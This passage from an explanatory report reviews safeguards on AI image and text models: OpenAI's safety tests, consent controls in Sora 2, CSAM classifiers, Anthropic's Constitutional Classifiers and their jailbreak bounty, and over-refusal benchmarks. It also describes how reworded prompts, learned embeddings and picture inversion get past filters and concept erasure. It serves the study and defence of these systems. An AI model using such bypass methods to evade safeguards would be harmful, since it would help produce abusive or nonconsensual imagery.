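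Only figures from the same test are comparable, so the rise in the headline figures across the three releases, from 0.87% to 1.09% to 1.72%, does not show that the safeguards got worse. Images 2.0 scored 0.87% in its own card but 1.64% as the baseline in the next release's card. OpenAI does not explain the difference, and the prompts, the grader or the safeguards may have changed between the two tests.

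### Limits that depend on recorded consent

Sora 2, the video generator that OpenAI launched in September 2025, dealt with consent more directly. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* lists the usual filters, which checked prompts, video frames, audio transcripts, comments and scene descriptions. Sora 2 also had a feature called cameos, which let people put themselves into generated videos. A user made a short recording of their face and voice, which Sora used to verify their identity and capture their likeness. The user then chose who else could use it. They could later withdraw that permission, view every video they appeared in, including other people's drafts, and remove any of those videos.

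The recording served as evidence from outside the request. GPT-4o's image generator could depict public figures unless they objected, whereas Sora 2 required them to enrol first. Users could have avoided this requirement by uploading photographs of real people, so OpenAI restricted such uploads at launch. This made the feature safer but the editor less useful, since even someone with a friend's consent could not simply upload the friend's photograph.

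Such permission does not cover every scene, so Sora 2 still needed its filters. Removing a video also does not delete copies others have saved.

### Rules that a model learns in training

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, sets seven hard constraints, but only the ban on CSAM applies directly to the edits discussed here. Claude does not generate photographs, so it mainly edits text. It has to use judgement about requests for a forged letter or a sexual story about a real neighbour, weighing the likely harm against the legitimate uses.

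Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution. It uses Claude models to write example conversations and rank possible answers based on the constitution. Further training on this material makes Claude more likely to give answers that fit the constitution. The seven constraints cannot conflict, because they restrict only Claude's own actions and refusing satisfies all of them at once.

A model applying a trained rule can use the whole conversation, which a separate filter may not receive. However, the rule exists only as a tendency in the weights. No component switches on when it applies, so a developer has to infer from the model's behaviour whether it has learned the rule. The model may follow an absolute rule very reliably but not always, and the theorem by Wolf et al. gives a reason to expect some such gap. Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution that it maintains other safeguards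 besides Claude itself. The document contains no test results, so it is evidence of what Anthropic intends but not of how often Claude complies.

### Detecting sexual images of children

Software can recognise known abuse images by matching hashes, short fingerprints computed from a picture. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation* describes comparing uploads with fingerprints from the company's own child safety team and from Thorn, a child-protection organisation. A new image has no stored fingerprint, so OpenAI also used a classifier from Thorn to find uncatalogued material. Generative editing makes finding such material more important, because each edit can create a new image.

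On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier of its own. According to Business Standard, it examines visual characteristics and produces risk scores that help reviewers decide which images to look at first. It has a separate signal for material that may be AI-generated. OpenAI developed the classifier with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the main American reporting system, and offers it free to vetted organisations. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) adds that an organisation must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC before it gets access. ROOST, a partner in the launch, makes a free tool for doing both.

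OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. It also reported that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse, which follows from the first result. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100, so the share of correct flags would rise from 10% to about 19%. This would help reviewers by giving them fewer images to look at, but it doesn't mean that the classifier finds more abuse.

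Early partners measured different things, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports:

| Partner | Result | Type of measure |
|---|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM | Share of flags that are correct |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | Share of flags that led to action |
| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations | Share of abusive material found |

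Only SafetyKit's figure measures missed material, and it implies that the classifier missed one in ten of the cases it should have caught. The results from fal and invideo AI are not comparable, because an image can deserve a report without leading to a ban, and how many flags are correct depends partly on who uses the platform.

OpenAI added penalties in ChatGPT at the same time. When its systems flag an attempt to find or generate abusive material, ChatGPT shows a warning that points the user to specialist support, removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, closure of the account and a report to the authorities. Even with the shortest pause, someone whom the system flags every time gets only one attempt a day from each account.

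The pause also makes false flags more harmful. A blocked picture is a nuisance, but a survivor who describes their own abuse could lose a conversation and a day's access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have commissioned guidance on how AI systems should respond to such disclosures. A 24-hour pause is a reasonable compromise between ignoring a flag and closing the account, as long as human reviewers examine the cases that lead to permanent penalties. The published reports do not include a figure for how many pauses are mistaken.

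Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, welcome OpenAI's published evaluation in a field where platforms have depended on a few opaque classifiers. The model card (OpenAI, 2026) covers performance across demographic groups, tests on live uploads and known limitations. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (April 2026) explains that such evaluations had been rare because fewer than five commercial classifiers for new abuse material existed, their makers faced little pressure to publish, and possessing the test data is a crime. Most outside researchers therefore cannot repeat the tests, so the developer's own figures are unusually important.

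### What self-reported tests can establish

Developers have evidence that outsiders lack. OpenAI can generate a picture, record that one check would have blocked it, and test whether another check would have blocked it too. An outside tester who receives an error message never sees the picture. Developers' tests are therefore the best available source on how layers of checks work together, and on whether a new version does worse than the last one on the same prompts.

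Developers' own tests are weaker evidence about determined users. OpenAI acknowledges that its results for Images 2.5 apply to a fixed set of prompts, so they may greatly understate how often the limits fail against someone who learns from each refusal. But OpenAI designed the prompts to be difficult, so the failure rate for ordinary users must be much lower.

The automated grader is another source of error. If it misses the same violations as the safety reasoning model, those pictures will count as safe. If the grader and the checks had all missed another 50 violating pictures in the instant-mode test for Images 2.0, the number undetected would be 77 instead of 27, and the checks would have caught 89.5% of violating pictures instead of 96.1%. Taking ten judgements from one grader reduces random mistakes but not those it shares with the safety model. A sample labelled by people outside the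 company would help to measure the problem, but the cards do not report one.

Developers also choose which results to publish. For Images 2.0, OpenAI tested its biological safeguards on 772 images and reported that they performed comparably to its systems for text, but gave no rates for either. The image cards also omit false refusal rates, which is more serious because a developer can improve every figure in the cards by blocking more requests.

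The number of forbidden pictures that reach users depends on how many people ask for them, which the tests don't measure. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) puts the company's total output at 4 billion images a week. Hardly any of those requests resemble the test prompts, so the 1.72% rate from the tests can't be applied to that total. But even if only one image in a million were forbidden and undetected, that would be 4,000 a week.

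## Experiments on reworded requests

OpenAI tested its image models on fixed sets of prompts, so its results don't show what happens when a user rewords a refused request. Other researchers have paid people to attack a safeguard, or have compared how systems respond to matched requests. The most thorough of these experiments concern text, and only some of their findings apply to image editing.

### Why rewording can work

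A generator has to work out what an instruction means to carry it out, but a filter can score well with much less understanding. If most of the forbidden requests in its training data contain certain words, the filter may learn to flag those words and miss requests that mean the same thing but are worded differently.

Yang and colleagues found signs of this in OpenAI's small image model. It refused every request using one of their three harmful instructions but carried out 33% of those using another, although a moderation classifier gave both instructions the same score. They suspect that a particular word triggered the refusals. But the two instructions also ask for different things, so this is weak evidence on its own.

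Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *OVERT*, using harmless prompts that image generators tend to refuse. They had a language model rewrite the prompts and sent both versions to DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT. For prompts that touched on illegal activities, refusals fell from 74% to 3%. Human reviewers judged that 44% of the rewrites kept the original meaning. If these figures describe the same prompts, at least 71 of every 100 went from refused to accepted but only 56 changed in meaning, so at least 15 were accepted because of the wording alone.

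In safety training, a model learns to refuse from examples, so it may not recognise a forbidden request in a phrasing or language that the examples barely cover. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that their filters generally caught more attacks when the training examples included more kinds of variation, such as translations and paraphrases. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the translations.

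*When the Editing Intent Is Split* (Ye, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that editing models can also carry out a harmful edit when the text and the picture each look harmless. Checks that judge the whole intended edit catch more of these requests.

### Turning written rules into a filter

Constitutional Classifiers are text filters that Anthropic trains using a written list of rules. The list is separate from Claude's constitution and covers a single subject, such as chemical weapons. It names both permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as explanations of how to purify restricted chemicals.

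Sharma and colleagues turn the rules into training data using a model that Anthropic has trained to be helpful but not to refuse. This model writes questions for every category on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and adding known ways of disguising a request. A language model also invents new attacks. The researchers add ordinary questions and answers from contractors so that the filters learn what to allow. They then fine-tune two language models on the combined data, one to check the user's input and the other to check the answer.

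The output classifier works while the answer is still being written. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Write $s_t$ for the estimate after token $t$. During training, the researchers score the classifier on

$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,s_t + \omega \max_{\tau \le t} s_\tau$$

where $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Suppose the first three estimates are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The value of $p_3$ is 0.2 when $\omega$ is 0, 0.45 when it is 0.5, and 0.7 when it is 1. By the end, one false alarm therefore counts against the classifier for the rest of a harmless answer. This matches how people use the system, because a user whose answer has stopped never sees the remainder.

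### Thousands of hours of attacks

Anthropic recruited attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on nearly every forbidden question in a subject. The test used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

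None of the 113 reports that participants submitted answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that level. When the researchers required the same detail as the unguarded model, no report answered more than five questions, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports.

The filters in this test were a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a commercial product. The programme also exposed a fault outside the filters. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers discovered that their software had kept sending up to 128 tokens of text after the output classifier flagged the answer.

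About 14% of a sample of the attackers' prompts succeeded when Claude had only its refusal training. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that the input classifier missed.

Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper system that refused much less. Its rules covered only chemical weapons and listed more permitted content. They tested it with 5,681 automated attacks of kinds left out of the training data. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and less than 5% of the time with them. In 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, with a larger increase for questions about chemistry. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

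These results are impressive, but the thousands of hours of attacks were on one filter and the low rate of false refusals was measured on another, which no human attackers had tried to beat. Quoting the two results together makes the defence look better than the evidence justifies.

### Judging the question and the answer together

Anthropic's earlier system used two classifiers that each saw only part of a conversation, so a harmful answer could look harmless when checked without the question. In the next version, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer in light of the question. This took 50% more compute, so they added a smaller model that checks all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges, about 10%, to the larger one.

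In the final system, a probe replaces the smaller model. A probe is a short formula that uses numbers the guarded model has already calculated while writing its answer:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ lists the model's internal values at a given token, $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one mid-sized model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

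The table gives the results for all four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Running cost | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
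| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is in compute, as the final system uses about one-fortieth as much as the exchange classifier and about one-twenty-ninth as much as the separate pair. Its false refusal rate was 0.05%, compared with 0.073% for the separate classifiers in the same comparison. Cunningham and colleagues also contrast their 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, which makes the improvement look larger.

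The evidence that the final system is the most secure is also weak. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. If it were no more secure than the two-stage system, attackers would find about 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 48%. The evidence for judging the question and answer together is stronger, because attackers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to the three designs that do so, less than half the rate for the separate classifiers.

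None of the bounty participants found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage or final system. Experts outside the programme found some for the two-stage system, but needed considerable effort and automated tools. A low rate per thousand queries is only limited reassurance, because an attacker can reuse and share a method that works.

### Why the results may not carry over to pictures

The principle behind the exchange classifier suits image editing well. OpenAI already analyses the upload and the instruction together in Images 2.5, and a service could also compare both with the finished picture. But Anthropic's success rates are weak evidence of how often such a check would fail.

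Anthropic set out to stop people from getting a whole series of detailed answers, because building a weapon takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step has about a 0.6% chance of getting ten in a row. Undressing someone in a photograph takes one successful edit, so an attacker with the same odds would have a 60% chance of succeeding.

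Disguising a request can also make a text answer worse. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of the questions in a difficult science test, but only 49% when Cunningham and colleagues applied one method of disguise and 32.3% when they applied another. Errors like these could ruin a set of technical instructions, whereas a picture can lose some quality and still humiliate the person in it.

Training data is another obstacle. A language model can easily write thousands of forbidden questions and answers, but generating sexual images of children to train a filter would be a crime in many countries, and generating intimate images of real people would repeat the abuse the filter is meant to prevent. Developers could use drawings, invented adults or existing classifiers instead, but a filter trained on substitutes might miss some of the real material. The filter's input would still not show whether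 the person depicted had consented, an issue that doesn't arise with requests for nerve agent instructions.

### Benchmarks and guard models for image editing

EditSafetyBench, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, tests editing systems directly. It covers 11 categories, from hate and self-harm to political content and spam. Outside the sexual category, the two commercial systems differed widely. OpenAI's model carried out 70.4% of edits on unsafe political pictures, and Google's carried out 34.8%.

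On everyday photographs, the OpenAI model's refusal rate for harmful instructions fell from 81.6% to 68.5%, while Gemini's hardly changed. The drop is worrying because a person who wants to misuse someone's picture will usually start with an ordinary one.

Two other benchmarks test combinations that a filter could miss. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) presents Uni-SafeBench, whose editing task starts with a harmless picture and asks for a change that makes it harmful. A separate set of questions pairs a harmless picture with harmless text, but the two together imply harm. *UniSAFE* (2026) includes four-turn sequences in which the model generates a picture and then edits it step by step. Unlike tests of single edits, these sequences show whether a system detects where a series of small changes is leading.

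Guard models, which judge content for another system, have benchmarks too. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* uses an image editor to turn unsafe pictures into nearly identical safe ones, for example by replacing a weapon with a camera. People labelled 62 such pairs under five policies, and the share of pictures labelled unsafe ranged from zero under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest. A guard that has only memorised one set of rules will do badly when the rules change.

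The paper's own guard model, SafeGuard-VL, first learns to describe harmful details from about 100,000 pictures, then gets rewards for correct verdicts under a written policy. On UnsafeBench, the collection that also supplied the pictures for EditSafetyBench, it scored 72.2 overall, compared with 56.5 for the best general-purpose model and 47.3 for ShieldGemma 2, Google's guard model. It scored 89.0 on sexual content but only 50.6 on hate. Some of the competing scores come from earlier publications. More importantly for editing, UnsafeBench tests the guard on one picture at a time, so a high score doesn't show that it can recognise a harmful change to an acceptable photograph.

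### What false-refusal tests find

Cheng and colleagues built OVERT to measure how often image generators refuse acceptable prompts. It contains 4,600 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a request for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy buildings in the video game Minecraft. A matching set has 1,785 harmful prompts, and both sets cover nine categories.

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the harmless prompts in OVERT and filtered out any that seemed harmful. Because the same model did both jobs, the researchers had people check 100 prompts per category. In every category, the reviewers found that more than 92% of the prompts Gemini had labelled harmless were in fact harmless. The researchers also kept only prompts that another model often refused, so the refusal rates in OVERT are much higher than ordinary users would experience.

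Three vision-language models voted on whether each returned picture was harmful. In the table, a system counts as handling a harmful prompt safely if it refused or if most of the models judged its picture harmless. The results come from smaller samples of at most 1,800 harmless prompts.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts handled safely |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 19.5% |
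| DALL·E 3 through OpenAI's developer service | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that safety trades off strongly against usefulness, and the two versions of DALL·E 3 fit that conclusion. For every 100 prompts of each kind, the ChatGPT version, which the researchers suspect used the same filters with stricter settings, handled about 15 more harmful ones safely than the developer version and refused about 33 more harmless ones. But the developer version did better than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro on both measures. A better filter can reduce both kinds of error, even though making a given filter stricter usually reduces one and increases the other.

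Some systems refused harmless prompts about illegal activities more often than harmful ones. DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless prompts and 67% of the harmful ones, and FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% and 58.4%. The four systems other than Stable Diffusion also refused between 34% and 68% of harmless prompts related to sexual content.

These models are now old, and OVERT does not test edits. In EditSafetyBench, Gemini and the OpenAI model each blocked about one in five requests to blur, hide or tone down something in an unsafe picture. A person trying to cover identifying details in an abusive image before reporting it could be refused too.

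### How the test changes the rate

Results like these are hard to compare because the design of a test can affect the reported rate more than the safeguard does. Suppose a system returns a violating picture on 4% of attempts at a forbidden edit, returns a harmless picture on 11%, and refuses the rest. Each attempt is independent.

| How the tester counts | Reported success rate |
|---|---:|
| One try, violating pictures only | 4% |
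| One try, with a grader that flags 90% of violating pictures and 30% of harmless ones | 6.9% |
| Any violating picture in three tries | 11.5% |
| One try, any returned picture | 15% |
| Any violating picture in 50 tries | 87% |

In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues found differences this large in published research. In one comparison, a new attack on a language model succeeded on 89% of forbidden requests and an older one on 31%. The new attack could choose the best of 392 responses to each request, while the older one got a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 supposedly harmful prompts from another study, undisguised, to a model that had ranked among the safest. Counting a prompt as successful if any of 50 tries worked, they got a success rate of 83%.

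When each request is tried only once, the average success rate can be the same whether a few requests always get through or every request sometimes does. To tell these apart, a developer would need to try each request repeatedly and report its results separately.

Mistakes by the grader can also create a difference between equally safe systems. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is

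$$\text{reported rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the grader recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems have a true rate of 50% and the grader is right 80% of the time on each. The reported rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if, for instance, TPR and FPR are 90% and 30% on the first system but 76% and 16% on the second. When successes are rare, small errors matter more. With a true rate of 1%, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of just 1%, the test would report 1.9%.

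Attackers can also exploit a grader. Sharma and colleagues found that many of the best-scoring reports in their bounty programme contained rambling answers that earned points through their length. The prompts may also be poorly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten political prompts that the earlier study had classed as violations of OpenAI's policy, and considered one a clear violation, seven borderline and two acceptable.

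The security company White Circle tested image generators in autumn 2026 and counted an attack as successful if at least one of three images broke the nudity rules. According to EURweb, the success rate was 9.5% for Google's Nano Banana 2 and 20.7% for Nano Banana 2.1, and 3.3% for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 7.8% for its successor. The cause of the rise is not established, as Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* also notes. OpenAI's own tests had found no significant difference between its two generations of models, but they used fixed prompts, so both results can be correct.

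## Experiments on limits built into the model or the photograph

Filters and guard models run alongside a generator, so someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) points out that users could easily disable Stable Diffusion's safety checker. A developer can instead limit the model itself by keeping forbidden material out of the training data or changing the finished weights. The owner of a photograph can alter it before publishing it to try to prevent AI edits. Most of the experiments on weights used Stable Diffusion 1.4 (2022), so their results apply only indirectly to current editors.

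### Filtering the training data

The makers of Stable Diffusion trained version 2.0 on a collection from which they had removed explicit images. The training took 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota and colleagues then gave versions 1.4 and 2.0 the same 4,703 benchmark prompts, which tend to produce inappropriate pictures. A nudity detector flagged 796 pictures from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0.

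Filtering the data therefore seems to have removed only about half of the problem. The comparison is rough, because the detector makes mistakes and the two versions use different text encoders. Some nudity is likely to survive filtering, because the filter misses some explicit pictures among billions and a generator can combine things it has learned separately. A model trained without any pictures of green horses, for example, can still draw one. For the same reason, removing abusive images of children from the training data is not enough if the data still contains adult nudity and ordinary pictures of children.

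Filtering also has to happen before training, so fixing a problem discovered later means retraining the model, which is expensive. Users complained that version 2.0 produced worse pictures. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) likewise lists poorer generalisation as a drawback of retraining on filtered data.

### Erasing a concept from the weights

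Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method that Gandikota and colleagues proposed, starts from a finished model and needs only the name of the unwanted concept. It uses two copies of the model, one frozen and one in training. The copy in training starts to draw the concept and stops partway, which leaves a noisy picture, $x_t$. The frozen copy predicts the noise in $x_t$ twice, once with the concept's name as the prompt and once with no prompt. ESD combines the two predictions into a target:

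$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_\varnothing - \eta\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

Here $\epsilon_\varnothing$ is the prediction without a prompt, $\epsilon_c$ is the prediction with the concept's name, and $\eta$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the erasure. The difference in brackets is the concept's direction, the change its name makes to the prediction. The formula resembles the earlier guidance formula, but the minus sign moves the prediction away from the concept.

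ESD then adjusts the weights of the copy in training so that its own prediction for the concept moves toward the target. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes the loss as an average squared distance:

$$L_{\text{ESD}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\text{target}} \rVert^2$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights in training, $c$ for the concept, $t$ for the denoising step, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over many noisy pictures.

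In a simplified example where each prediction has two numbers instead of the thousands in a real one, $\epsilon_\varnothing$ is (0.2, 0.5) and $\epsilon_c$ is (0.6, 0.2), so the concept's direction is (0.4, −0.3). With $\eta = 1$, the target is (0.2 − 0.4, 0.5 + 0.3) = (−0.2, 0.8). Before training, the model predicts (0.6, 0.2), so the squared distance to the target is 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, which training reduces toward zero.

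The effect grows during generation, which multiplies the difference that a prompt makes by a guidance factor. With a factor of 2, the original model would use (0.2, 0.5) + 2 × (0.4, −0.3) = (1.0, −0.1). If training has reached the target and has not changed the prediction made without a prompt, the erased model would use (0.2, 0.5) + 2 × (−0.4, 0.3) = (−0.6, 1.1), so asking for the concept would push the picture away from it.

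ESD trains without forbidden pictures, which avoids the legal obstacle to training on CSAM, although testing the result would still mean trying to generate some. The method can also be adapted to newer models. Kontext and similar editors predict a velocity instead of noise, and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version of the loss for velocities.

The choice of weights matters. Some layers, known as cross-attention, are where the words of the prompt influence the picture. Training only these layers suits the style of a named artist, because it erases the style mainly when the prompt contains the name. Nudity can appear without any mention in the prompt, so Gandikota and colleagues train the other layers to erase it. With $\eta = 1$, this cut the number of flagged pictures from 796 to 134. Stronger erasure removed more nudity but damaged unrelated pictures:

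| Strength $\eta$ | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

The last column shows how much less often a classifier recognised the objects the model was asked to draw. Going from the weakest setting to the strongest reduces nudity by another 9 points but lowers accuracy by 27 points, a trade-off few developers would accept for a general-purpose product.

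Gandikota and colleagues also erased ten kinds of object, one at a time. The classifier's average accuracy on the erased object fell from 78.2% to 12.6%, and its accuracy on the other nine fell from 78.2% to 63.2%. The results varied widely. Erasing French horns removed almost all of them but cut accuracy on the other objects to 49.4%. Accuracy on churches fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%, because the model sometimes removed the crosses and left the buildings.

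*CRCE* (2025) objects that ESD ignores how the target concept relates to others. *All but One* (2023) reports that ESD tends to replace the erased concept with something unrelated and to disturb the layout of other pictures. Disturbing the layout is especially serious for an editing tool, which has to leave most of the photograph unchanged.

### Training against an attacker

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, tested ESD, the erasure method that Gandikota and colleagues claimed users could not circumvent even if they had the weights. They ran an automated search for altered prompts, starting from prompts for which the original model always produced nudity. The attack success rate against ESD was 73.24%.

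Their own method, AdvUnlearn, treats erasure as a game between two players. The attacker looks for an altered prompt that makes the erased model predict what the original model would have predicted for the forbidden concept. The defender then changes the weights to erase whatever that prompt revives:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{erase}}(\theta, c^*) \quad \text{where} \quad c^* = \arg\min_{c'}\; L_{\text{attack}}(\theta, c')$$

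$c'$ is a candidate prompt, which may differ from the original only by a limited amount, and $c^*$ is the best one the attacker finds. $L_{\text{attack}}$ measures the gap between the two models' predictions, and $L_{\text{erase}}$ is the ESD loss applied to $c^*$. The two steps alternate for 1,000 rounds because each change to the weights can create a new weakness.

This basic form of the game badly damages ordinary pictures. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a penalty for changing the model's predictions on harmless prompts taken from a set of 243. They also compare training the noise predictor, the network that draws the picture, with training the text encoder, which converts the prompt into numbers. The table gives their results for nudity. FID measures the statistical distance between generated and real pictures, so lower is better.

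| Method | Part trained | Attack success rate | FID |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None (original model) | – | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | Noise predictor | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with an attacker, no penalty | Noise predictor | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | Noise predictor | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

The last row is the best compromise. The percentages are consistent with a test of 142 prompts, so about 30 still led to nudity. AdvUnlearn did better on narrower concepts. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time for Van Gogh's style, compared with 36% for ESD, and 6% of the time for churches, compared with 60% for ESD. But these figures are for attacks that search over words. When the attacker could instead learn a new embedding to use in place of a word, the success rates against AdvUnlearn rose to 39.44% for nudity, 28% for Van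 Gogh's style and 36% for churches.

The defence also depends on how strong an attack the developer can simulate with the available computing time. AdvUnlearn took 78.57 seconds per round on one processor, or about 22 hours for 1,000 rounds. A faster version would take about 3.4 hours, but attacks on it succeeded 28.87% of the time. Yin and colleagues explain that such shortcuts weaken the defence because the simulated attack relies on random samples. With few samples, it finds inputs that represent the concept less accurately, so the model is trained against a weaker attack. Their method adds information from the text encoder to the search, and they report a training time of 4 minutes per concept.

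*AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the weakness to erasing a single word. After ESD erased "nudity", the model's predictions for "naked" also shifted considerably, but those for "sexual" and "erotic" shifted much less. AEGIS keeps the attacker and adds a second search for a point near the centre of these related meanings. It replaces $\epsilon_c$ in the ESD target with the prediction for that point, so training pushes the model away from the whole group.

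AEGIS also limits the damage to other pictures without using a set of harmless prompts. It tracks how far the weights have moved from their original values and corrects training steps that would move them further. Suppose two weights have moved by (−1, 1) and the erasure gradient is (2, 1). Training subtracts a small multiple of the gradient, which would take the weights further from their original values. At full strength, AEGIS adds half of (−1, 1) to the gradient, giving (1.5, 1.5), which is at right angles to (−1, 1). A small step then leaves the distance almost unchanged while still reducing the erasure loss.

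With the prompt search that Zhang and colleagues used, attacks on AEGIS succeeded 8.45% of the time, and its FID was 17.43. Another search succeeded 12.06% of the time. The fairer comparison with AdvUnlearn uses its version with a trained text encoder, which had an attack success rate of 21.13%. AEGIS is clearly better, with about 12 successful prompts against 30. Li and colleagues instead cite 64.79%, the rate for the AdvUnlearn version with a trained noise predictor, but list it beside the FID of the text-encoder version. AEGIS's lead over SalUn, an earlier method with about 16 successful prompts, could be luck, but SalUn damaged ordinary pictures much more, with an FID of 33.62.

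### When the concept arrives in a picture

An image-editing model receives a photograph as well as text, but most erasure methods train only its response to text. M-ErasureBench, a benchmark from Weng and colleagues, measures the effect of this omission. It tests ESD; UCE, which edits the layers linking text and image; and Receler, which trains against adversarial prompts.

Besides ordinary prompts, the benchmark uses two kinds of input that start from a picture. The first is a new embedding, which a user computes from a reference picture of a particular object and then uses like a word to make the model draw that object. The second is noise from inversion, a common editing technique that runs the denoising process backwards, from a finished picture to the noise that would have produced it. The editor then runs the process forwards again with a new instruction. Inversion preserves detail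 because the noise contains much of the original picture.

The table shows how often the erased concept appeared in the output. The original model drew it for 96.1% of ordinary prompts.

| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary text prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
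| Picture inverted with the original model, no text | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Picture inverted with the erased model, no text | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

Receler's training against adversarial prompts protected it well from embeddings learned elsewhere but hardly at all from inverted pictures. Such training makes the model's response to text more robust, but the tests in the last two rows use no text.

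The result applies directly when someone uploads a picture that already contains forbidden material and asks for a variation. A developer who has tested the erased model only with prompts would greatly overestimate how well the limit holds. The result is less informative about undressing someone, because the upload shows a clothed person and the model would have to add the nudity. The rates for inverted pictures are high partly because the object was already in the picture and the model returned it. The benchmark also covers ten everyday categories, such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and does not test nudity.

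Weng and colleagues also propose a fix, IRECE, that needs no retraining. Partway through denoising, it uses the model's cross-attention to find the region associated with the erased concept and replaces that region with fresh noise. For pictures inverted with the erased model, the reproduction rates fell to 35.1% for ESD, 54.4% for UCE and 42.2% for Receler. This is a large gain for a service that controls its own software. But IRECE runs alongside the weights, so people who download the model can remove it, as they can a filter.

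### Whether erasure removes the ability

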